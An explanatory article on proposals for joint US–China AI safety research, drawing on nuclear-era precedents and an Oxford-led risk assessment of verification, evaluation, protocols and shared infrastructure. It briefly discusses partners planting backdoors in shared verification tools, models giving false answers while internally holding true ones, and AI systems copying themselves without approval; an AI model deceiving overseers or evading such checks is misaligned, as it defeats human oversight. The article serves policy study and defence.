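# Proposals for joint US–China technical research on AI safety

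## What joint research on AI safety would involve

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways their developers did not intend. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimated that it made up about 2 per cent of all AI research, using a broad definition of the field and data to the end of 2023. Authors at American organisations contributed to 30 per cent of the safety papers and authors at Chinese ones to 12 per cent, though the count excludes work that appeared only in Chinese.

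Since 2023, scientists, think tanks and officials in the United States and China have proposed that the two countries do some AI safety research together. Most of the proposals concern ways to check claims about AI systems, test what the systems can do, or understand how they work internally. As of December 2026, nobody has funded a joint program to do any of this research.

### Cooperation, coordination and collaboration

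People who write about the subject use "cooperation" for anything from a communiqué to a shared laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to cover both coordination and collaboration. In coordination, several parties acknowledge common views or pursue agreed goals separately and in parallel. In collaboration, they pursue the goals through joint work.

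One example of coordination is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union affirmed a "shared intent" to steer AI towards good uses and said they planned to share best practices and test datasets, "as appropriate". The statement created no project or budget and left each government to act on it at home. The United States signed it, but China did not.

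One example of collaboration is the testing of OpenAI's model o1 by the American and British AI safety institutes before the company released it in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Although the two countries are close allies, each institute ran its own tests. The staffs helped each other with method and with interpreting the findings, and showed OpenAI their first results before the release. Between them, the institutes covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Both published results on the last two fields, but only the American institute published results on biology. To test hacking, the Americans used 40 public competition exercises, while the British used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed.

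A joint program is research with a shared agenda, participants from both countries and committed funding. A US–China version of the o1 test would qualify if the two governments agreed on what to test, staffed it from both sides and paid for it, but talks about holding such a test would not.

### Verification, evaluation and interpretability

Verification means technical procedures that let one party check another's claim about an AI system, its training or its computing hardware. If two governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model, each would need a way to check the other's account without giving up its own trade secrets. A typical research question is whether a developer can prove how much computing a training run used without revealing the model itself. Another is how to confirm or refute a developer's claim that it trained a given model on a given dataset.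 Bucknall and colleagues distinguish this from working out what data went into a model when the developer has made no claim about it. Checking a stated claim can reveal less, which is much of its appeal between rivals, although inspectors who enter a data centre may still learn about its hardware and that hardware's weak points.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. In the o1 evaluation, the American institute tested whether the model could find and exploit flaws in software. It used 40 challenges from hacking competitions in which contestants break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers gave o1 ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The model solved 45 per cent of the challenges at least once, compared with 35 per cent for the best comparison model.

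Newer models have long since overtaken o1, but the exercise exposed a problem that remains. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Techniques for getting the best possible performance from a model during a test are called elicitation. US AISI and UK AISI warned that their error bars did not account for how much the results might change with a different set-up. How to tell whether a model that failed a test could have passed with better elicitation is an open research question. It is also a sensitive one, because a technique that raises a test score may also raise performance outside the test.

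Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts; nobody writes down the rules it follows. Its developers can read all of these numbers and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore record what happens inside the model as it works, look for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning, and alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. They might investigate, for example, whether a model that gives a false answer contains the true one in its internal computations. Evaluation alone could miss this, because it covers only the model's answers. The work requires access to the parameters, so outside researchers mostly rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine.

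### When safety research also makes models more useful

Some safety research also improves a model's general performance, a side effect known as a capability externality. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique from alignment, the branch of research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

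The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a second model to predict what the contractors would prefer. Finally, the team adjusted the first model so that its answers scored well with the second.

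The resulting models did better than GPT-3 on several measures. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, they made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. They produced about a quarter less toxic text when prompted to be respectful, though they showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. Contractors also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

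A laboratory that learns RLHF to make its models safer also gets a better product. This creates a dual-use risk, meaning that knowledge produced for safety may also help someone build more capable or more harmful systems. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, point out that giving such a technique to a rival would help it build more useful systems of every kind, including offensive ones. They add that interpretability work done for safety seems to have contributed to models that can take in longer texts, which makes the models more capable and not only more obedient.

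The risk that sharing safety research will improve a rival's AI capabilities depends on the technique. RLHF made GPT-3 easier to direct, but it also lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests until the team changed the training to compensate. OpenAI published the method in 2022, so a government would gain no protection by withholding the basic version from a rival today. The concern is stronger for techniques that are still private. Guest and Williams suggest starting with research that seems to contribute little to capabilities, such as detecting when a system is behaving abnormally or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact.

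Researchers can also partly measure how much safety research overlaps with general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that anyone who proposes a new safety test report how closely its scores track general capability. If the two rise together, more capable models will probably do better on the test anyway, so progress on it is weak evidence of a distinct gain in safety. A low correlation would give negotiators a firmer basis for discussion than the label "safety", though it would not prove that a line of research is harmless to share.

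### Why rivals would do this at all

Some risks cross borders, and no country can manage them alone. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency for this reason. An AI system developed in one country may likewise cause harm in the other, and a criminal group may use a model developed in any country.

A country may also want its rival to avoid an accident. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Similarly, a state that found a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval might benefit from sharing it, provided the method revealed no commercial or military secrets. This seems the strongest argument for sharing, because it holds even if the rival offers nothing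 in return. But that condition is hard to meet, because a method for controlling a system can be hard to separate from a method for making it useful, as with RLHF.

Cooperation can also reduce uncertainty. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, using certified sensors whose fixed resolution kept them from seeing more than the other side had agreed to show. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty. The benefit is less certain for AI, because a government that learns exactly what its rival can do may feel safer or may feel free to act more boldly. Guest and Williams cite two formal models of technology races that disagree about whether more disclosure always makes the race more dangerous, as one finds, or does so only where a small lead greatly improves the odds of finishing first.

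The remaining reason for joint research is to share costs. Russia and the United States shared the cost of the International Space Station, and a group of countries that includes rivals is building the ITER fusion reactor. But ITER is nine years behind schedule, and private firms may overtake it. Cost-sharing matters most for universities, because some safety experiments need more computing power than an academic group can afford, while the largest AI companies have less need for a foreign partner's money.

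A joint project may still be unwise, because it can leak secrets or give a partner the chance to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw in software, hardware or a model for later use. Bucknall and colleagues weigh four such risks in each research area and judge that work on verification is easier to share than work on evaluation.

### Who would take part

The proposals repeatedly name five kinds of participant: universities, companies, AI safety institutes, unofficial dialogues and governments. Universities have collaborated across the border the longest. Companies have the most capable models and have also done joint research. Microsoft opened Microsoft Research Asia in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. American critics of cooperation can cite the same laboratory, because such ventures also helped China's technology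 industry considerably.

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets the change as part of Washington's turn from shared risk management to competition. CAISI works with companies under voluntary agreements. OpenAI says that it and CAISI, along with CAISI's British counterpart, tried to break the company's safeguards against biological misuse. It also describes close collaboration with "allied governments", a phrase that excludes China. The nearest Chinese equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the subject of *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and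 Guest, 2025).

Experts also meet in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks held without their governments. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate advanced AI. Such meetings can produce a research agenda, but they cannot commit public money or permit anyone to share controlled technology. Governments can do both, but the US and Chinese governments have worked together much less than their scientists have. AI was first on the agenda of a US–China summit in 2023. The two governments held one dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks resumed in 2026, and Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has urged both governments to move quickly.

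American and Chinese academics write many papers together. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports more than 46,000 joint AI papers over a decade, more than for any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign author. In research on AI bias, however, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 13 US–China papers and 29 between the United States and Britain.

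Total counts of joint papers overstate how closely the two countries collaborate, because both publish so much. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares the actual number of joint papers with the number expected if countries chose partners at random in proportion to their activity. It finds that US–China co-authorship grew between 2000 and 2021 but fell further and further below the expected number. More recent figures show little change. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7 per cent) were collaborations between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 per cent) in 2024, according to Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*.

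Even much more coauthorship would not amount to a joint program. Two professors who write a paper together choose a question that suits them, usually pay for the work from grants they already hold, and may stop when the paper is out. Nobody has agreed on what the two countries most need to find out. That hardly matters for many topics, since a good result is useful whoever chose the question, but it matters a great deal for verification. A verification method is worthless unless both governments trust it, and Bucknall and colleagues expect trust to come more easily if both sides helped to build it.

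## Nuclear precedents for technical work between rivals

American scientists have worked with nuclear rivals in three cases relevant to the AI proposals. In the 1960s the United States explained to the Soviet Union how to lock a warhead. In 1988 scientists from the two countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In the 1990s American weapons laboratories held workshops with their Chinese counterparts, but these exchanges collapsed in 1999, five years after Washington approved them.

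### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code held by higher command. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where an ally or a rogue officer might otherwise have been able to set one off. The Soviet Union faced the same danger, and an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech.

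The United States explained the principle of permissive action links (PALs) but kept the engineering secret. It could do this because the first PALs were essentially combination locks on the weapon's electrical circuit, simple enough for a competent engineer to design from that description. Knowing that American weapons had locks did not help anyone open one or build a better bomb. Later PALs are harder to discuss because designers buried them deep inside the weapon so that a thief could not wire around them, and a full description of such a lock would also describe part of the warhead.

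In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding builds a general argument on this difference. Using government documents and interviews, the study compares American decisions about whether to offer nuclear safety and security help to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and later to China, Pakistan and Russia. Ding argues that such help depends on the technology as well as on a government's willingness to assist a rival. A state can pass on a simple device by describing it, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working side by side. The two countries' scientists must then already trust one another and spend time together, which raises the risk of giving away weapons secrets. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of politics, though, since Washington was also on much better terms with Moscow in the 1990s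 than with Beijing by the end of that decade.

China asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and was turned down. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen in 1982 and took the request back to Washington. Department of Energy officials replied that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. This account comes from *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes.

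By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads relied more on careful handling than on safe design. An accident that set off the conventional explosive at a single point might apparently cause a nuclear blast. They also suspected that Russia had already helped China with permissive action links (PALs), which lock warheads against unauthorized use. If they were right, the American refusal to share PALs delayed China's access to the technology but did not prevent it.

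### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing it, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. The stated reason for the delay was that the United States could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

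Seismologists estimate the size of a distant explosion from the waves it sends through the Earth. They average the readings of many stations to get a magnitude, then work out the yield (the energy released) from a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

A and B are constants taken from past explosions of known size. The bias correction allows for differences between test sites. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives an example of a large error, an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska that came out at 300 kilotons with the Nevada formula.

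In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that readings from Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. The smaller correction made tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Officials also misread the margin of error. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or below, and the same chance of registering above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not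 count on the error falling in its favour.

The margin would also have shrunk if analysts had combined measurements from different kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, their average is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). Two methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. The speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock give the yield. Based on four trials in Nevada, the administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons.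 But at yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable would shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not greatly improve on well-calibrated seismic stations.

The Soviet Union wanted to verify nuclear tests by seismic measurement, while the United States wanted to use CORRTEX. In December 1987 they agreed to try both, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each country would explode a device of between 100 and 150 kilotons at its own site while the other measured it. Methods that proved accurate would go into the treaty's verification system.

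The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Soviet press reports in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government translation series, describe the preparations for the second. American specialists had been working at the site since April and drilled two holes about 650 metres deep, one for the bomb and one for the sensing cable. For the test itself, 46 American experts were present. Both sides took CORRTEX-type measurements on site and seismic measurements from their own national stations, thousands of kilometres away.

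The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. American officials insisted that the test had been below the limit. The two readings are compatible, because a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 can easily give 160 for an explosion of 140, but CORRTEX, the more intrusive method, was not obviously the better one. Outside scientists had little chance of settling the question, because the US government refused to release the yields of the Soviet explosion and of five earlier Soviet tests, although the Soviet government had agreed to publication.

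The experiment nevertheless helped end the dispute. Negotiators completed detailed verification protocols, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists with the confidence-building steps that made this possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought getting to know American nuclear physicists mattered more than any procedure they developed.

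Van der Vink and Paine are more critical. By 1990 the limit constrained neither country much, since both had been free to test larger warheads until it took effect in 1976. CORRTEX also couldn't detect secret tests, because it requires a hole drilled beforehand. A Pentagon official who had just left the administration wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this as an advantage, since work on CORRTEX took time away from pursuing a complete test ban. On this account, the joint research was partly a way to delay a larger agreement. The institutions that judged whether a ban could be verified also wanted to continue testing. AI companies would have a similar conflict of interest if governments relied on them to judge whether limits on training could be verified.

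### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Contacts between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories began with basic physics. A Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos in 1978, shortly before the two countries established diplomatic relations, and in the 1980s Chinese researchers worked for long periods at the laboratory's particle accelerator, outside the classified areas. Weapons scientists came later, and in 1988 the visitors to Los Alamos included Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. Two years later, five Americans visited the Chinese test site and several weapons institutes, but three of them worked in intelligence, and China knew that they were not weapons scientists.

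The State Department authorised a formal exchange in July 1994. That October, Hecker took four colleagues to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The hosts proposed a long list of topics, including laser fusion, shock waves and computational physics, all of which have uses in weapons research. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science because he thought it would build trust for more sensitive work later, such as making warheads safer.

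Washington approved a much narrower program, which the State Department at first confined to nonproliferation and to safeguards, the measures that keep nuclear material from being stolen or diverted. Officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised the laboratories' contacts. Workshops started in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The program later added export controls, the environment and technologies for verifying arms agreements. In its first two years it held five large workshops and many smaller meetings. Its main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, at which the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and accounting methods into one system for protecting nuclear material. The Department of Energy ran the American side through its laboratories. Hecker gives no figure for the program's cost.

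According to Hecker, the controls led the laboratories to lose the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons designers, because mostly other people worked on the approved subjects. These subjects were the safest to share, but they were of limited interest to the designers, whom the Americans most wanted to know. A Chinese weapons official later told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters.

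The program ended over allegations that had little to do with its workshops. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. An informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with documents showing that China had detailed information on the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. In a classified report delivered in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos.

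The government then fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at the laboratory, and later held him in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

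An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage in 1999. It found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no effect yet on China's deployed weapons. It also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, including their possible benefits for safety and nonproliferation.

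The workshops cannot have been the source of the W-88 documents, because the informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshop. That does not rule out the earlier visits as a source, since they had been going on since 1978. Critics can also cite Hecker's own account. He believes that Chinese visitors mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories train people and organise research, and that this knowledge lasts longer than any stolen design. China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Rules against disclosing secrets would not have stopped that kind of learning, although China could get much of the same knowledge from American universities and published papers.

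American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact after the Cox Report, and China broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. When both sides tried to resume contact in the mid-2000s, the general in charge of China's nuclear weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Obama administration did not put the two statements in writing either, and the exchange between weapons laboratories never resumed.

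Civilian work recovered, and American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. A jointly planned training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing in 2016. Official engagement on civilian work has since stopped too, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. In July 2026, NTI helped bring experts from both countries to the centre for an unofficial dialogue.

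### How well the analogy fits AI

The scientists of 1988 were measuring explosive yield, which has a standard unit in which the treaty set its limit. A country can establish the true yield of its own test by radiochemical analysis, and others can then calibrate their instruments against that figure. Even so, the US and Soviet governments argued for more than a decade about the margin of error. AI has no comparable measure of danger. A model's score depends partly on how the test is set up, as with o1, and testers have no model of known ability to calibrate against. The nearest equivalent to yield is the computing power used to train a model, so it features heavily in proposals for verifying AI training. But it is a rough guide to what a model can do, since better methods get more out of the same chips.

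The two superpowers also owned their bombs, test sites and laboratories, so their leaders could order joint work once they agreed to it, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models. These companies' secrets are worth money to competitors at home and abroad. A US–China experiment on a frontier model would need the consent of the company that owns it, or a law compelling the company to take part.

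The Joint Verification Experiment also had a planned use for its results. A signed treaty still needed a verification protocol, and the two governments had promised in advance to adopt whatever methods worked. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States and China signed in 1996, played a similar but weaker role in their laboratory exchanges by giving both countries' weapons scientists a common problem. No treaty limits the development of advanced AI, so researchers would have to guess which claims a future agreement might require them to check.

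PALs raise a different difficulty, because the United States had already built the locks when it described them and could judge what the description would reveal. Nobody yet has a reliable way to control a highly capable AI system, so governments would be looking for one together without knowing in advance how else their findings could be used. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts the reasoning behind the PAL case, that a country may gain from a safer rival, but suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents.

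Those who still find the precedents useful point mainly to the value of contact between experts. RAND favours engaging early because a record of such contact can be critical to later cooperation. Participants in the 1988 experiment largely agree. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, called it the key to all the later collaboration with the Americans, which in the 1990s grew into a large effort to secure Russian nuclear material. But these are the recollections of people who enjoyed the work and believed in it, and relations between their governments were improving for other reasons. In the Chinese case, Hecker and his counterpart, Hu Side, had known each other for a decade by 2004 and both wanted to resume, but the dispute over the letter prevented them.

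A smaller project offers a better answer to the objections about treaties and state ownership. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Neither organization owned nuclear weapons, and the Reagan administration was then declining to negotiate a complete test ban. The stations showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments on its territory. A consortium of American universities then negotiated a permanent network. Van der Vink and Paine record that by 1993 eleven stations were operating in the former Soviet Union and a comparable number in the United States were sending data to Russia. In 1987 the White House had rejected a government version of the plan, while complaining that seismologists lacked data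 from inside the Soviet Union.

Universities and academies could do comparable work on AI with open-weight models, which they can examine without any company's permission. They could also copy the design of the 1988 experiment, in which each side tried its preferred method on the same explosion and compared the answers. For instance, two teams could train a small model with a known amount of computing power and see whose method estimated that amount more accurately. The two governments would then have measured error rates to discuss, which American and Soviet negotiators lacked for most of the 1980s. The result would not prove that the method works on the largest systems, which only a few companies can train.

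## The Oxford-led assessment of which research rivals can share

Seismology was a safe field for the scientists of 1986 to share because better seismic stations do little to improve bombs. Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of AI safety research would be similarly safe for rivals to share. They concluded that cooperating on verification and shared protocols is less challenging than cooperating on research infrastructure and evaluation, but they did not advise against any of the four.

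The paper has 22 authors. The two lead authors, Ben Bucknall and Saad Siddiqui, belong to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum. The others include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and researchers from RAND, Stanford, Cambridge and the Carnegie Endowment. None of the 22 lists a Chinese institution, so the ratings are a Western view of what both sides could safely share.

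The paper's ratings are structured judgements. The authors listed risks, drawing partly on game theory, and chose four areas in which international cooperation had begun or had prominent advocates. They then reasoned through each area one risk at a time, without running experiments or using a formula to turn their reasoning into ratings.

Existing safeguards are based mostly on who the partner is and the broad subject of the work. Universities check collaborators against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List of goods and software subject to American export controls. Companies report certain foreign investments to a US government committee. Few of these checks cover what a rival could do with a particular AI technique, and the authors wanted to fill that gap. Scientists still lacked such guidance in April 2026, when the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, called for advice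 on research that is "neither clearly a security risk nor clearly harmless".

### The four risks

One risk is that joint safety work advances the global frontier by making the world's most capable AI systems even more capable. Another is that it helps the rival in particular and so narrows a lead. Either can happen without the other. If American and Chinese researchers invent a training method together and publish it, they advance the frontier but may not change the gap between the countries. If American researchers teach Chinese colleagues a method that American companies already use, they narrow the gap without advancing the frontier.

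Joint work can also expose sensitive information about other technology. Researchers need to know a country's digital infrastructure in detail to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to it, and a foreign partner would learn those details too. Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm, for example by putting a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

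Bucknall and colleagues describe the risk of advancing a rival from the leading country's point of view. A country that is behind would welcome the advance, and presumably worries more about backdoors in its partner's technology.

Safety help could also lead a rival to take more risks, a danger that RAND describes and the four risks only partly cover. American officials withheld locks for nuclear weapons from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, a military might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable AI system into a role where it could start a crisis. Bucknall and colleagues mention that safety work can make a system more suitable for deployment, but they treat this as a gain in capability and do not ask whether a rival would then take more risks.

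### How the four areas compare

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as the safety frameworks in which AI companies state what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Infrastructure covers the hardware, software and organisations that support safety research, from computing clusters to programs for running tests. The authors rated each area for each risk, and no rating was above "moderate".

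| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

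Protocols do best because the people who write them mostly set down what all sides already know. They do not need access to an AI system, so they have little opportunity for sabotage. Verification does well because it usually confirms something that the owner of a system already knows and has declared. But formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, can uncover properties that the developers did not know about, which might help them improve the system. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives another reason to share verification work: every country gains if all of them adopt the same standard.

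Evaluation produces new knowledge about what a model can do, and sometimes about how to make it perform better. Infrastructure scores worst because it has so many uses. A partner can divert computers or software meant for safety research to other purposes, although the authors expect that other users of a shared system would have a good chance of noticing.

The differences are small. Evaluation scores half a step riskier than verification on three of the risks and the same on the chance to do harm. The assessment also does not specify how much each risk should count. A government that cared mainly about backdoors would have no reason to prefer verification to evaluation.

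### Two projects compared

A method for attesting to the computing power used in a training run would let a foreign government check the figure a developer declares. Knowing that figure does not improve anyone's model, so research on such methods should barely affect the global frontier. It should also do little to help the rival, as long as the two sides agree beforehand what the method will reveal. Proving only that the total stayed below an agreed limit would reveal less than disclosing the total, which a competitor could compare with the model's test scores to judge how efficiently the developer works.

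Sensitive information is harder to protect. If the verification method depends on a feature built into the chip, the researchers may need detailed knowledge of the chip's design. If it depends on inspectors, they may see what security systems a data centre uses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats such leaks as a central obstacle to many forms of verification. Some proposed devices would reduce the problem by working without knowledge of the particular chip.

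A partner could also plant a backdoor in the method and later report false totals without anyone noticing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) takes this approach in proposing an AI chip add-on whose design anyone could audit. Somebody would still have to inspect the finished chips to check that the factory followed the design.

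A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon raises more difficulties. The test itself doesn't make a model more capable, but developers sometimes compete to beat a hard test and improve their models in the process. The greater concern is that a rival could learn from helping to design the test, particularly about elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers have since written the phrase into some models' standing instructions.

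A weapons program could also use a numerical score to tell whether its own model was improving. RAND adds that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

The biological test contains weapons knowledge as well. Its questions suggest which steps specialists find difficult, and its marking scheme describes correct answers. Early prototypes of secure testing environments can keep test data private while a model is tested. Such environments would help two countries run each other's tests, but not write a test together, because co-authors have to read the questions.

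A partner's chance to do harm depends on how the work is divided. A shared list of questions offers less opportunity for sabotage than access to the model under test, although Bucknall and colleagues think it unlikely that a partner with such access could do harm completely undetected.

The computing method is clearly the easier of these two projects to share, but choosing other projects would reverse the result. A test of whether models give false answers in Chinese and English involves no state secrets, and each side would benefit from the other's knowledge of its own language. A verification method built into hardware might require chip designs that a company would not show even to a domestic competitor.

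The table does not reflect this, because the paper does not apply the same standard to every area. It rates verification as a minimal risk for advancing the frontier because partners can avoid the risky kinds, and it makes the same allowance for protocols. Yet it rates evaluation as a moderate risk for exposing information because of biological, chemical and hacking tests, although it notes elsewhere that partners could avoid those too. If partners may pick the safe projects in every area, much of the gap between verification and evaluation disappears. Negotiators would therefore do better to ask the four questions about each project than to rely on the ranking of areas.

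### A shared computing cluster

The most ambitious project in the paper is an international computing cluster for safety research. Several governments have begun to pay for public computing facilities for their own researchers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a partnership of states might have to build and maintain the international cluster.

The authors see two advantages besides access to more computing power. Pooling would bring economies of scale, as it has at CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and on the International Space Station. Partners could also use the cluster to test verification methods, such as tools that record what the machines are running, in a place where everyone has agreed to be monitored. If the tools worked, users would have more reason to trust the results of experiments run there.

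The comparison with CERN is weak in one respect, because a particle collider is of little use for anything except physics, while a cluster bought for safety research can train almost any AI system. The space station is a better example of cost-sharing between rivals, since Russia and the United States have kept operating it even when relations were very bad. But China has never been a partner in it, and the Russians and Americans each run their own segment. The nearest equivalent in AI might be two national clusters with common software and agreed experiments, an arrangement that would not require either country to hand over chips.

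Bucknall and colleagues do not say who would run the cluster or pay for it. An earlier paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), goes further and describes an AI Safety Project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models, to which countries would contribute collectively. The project would publish its safety findings. Member states could own any commercially valuable inventions together or license them cheaply. This would encourage countries to join, but also to pursue commercially valuable work, which is the kind most likely to help a rival.

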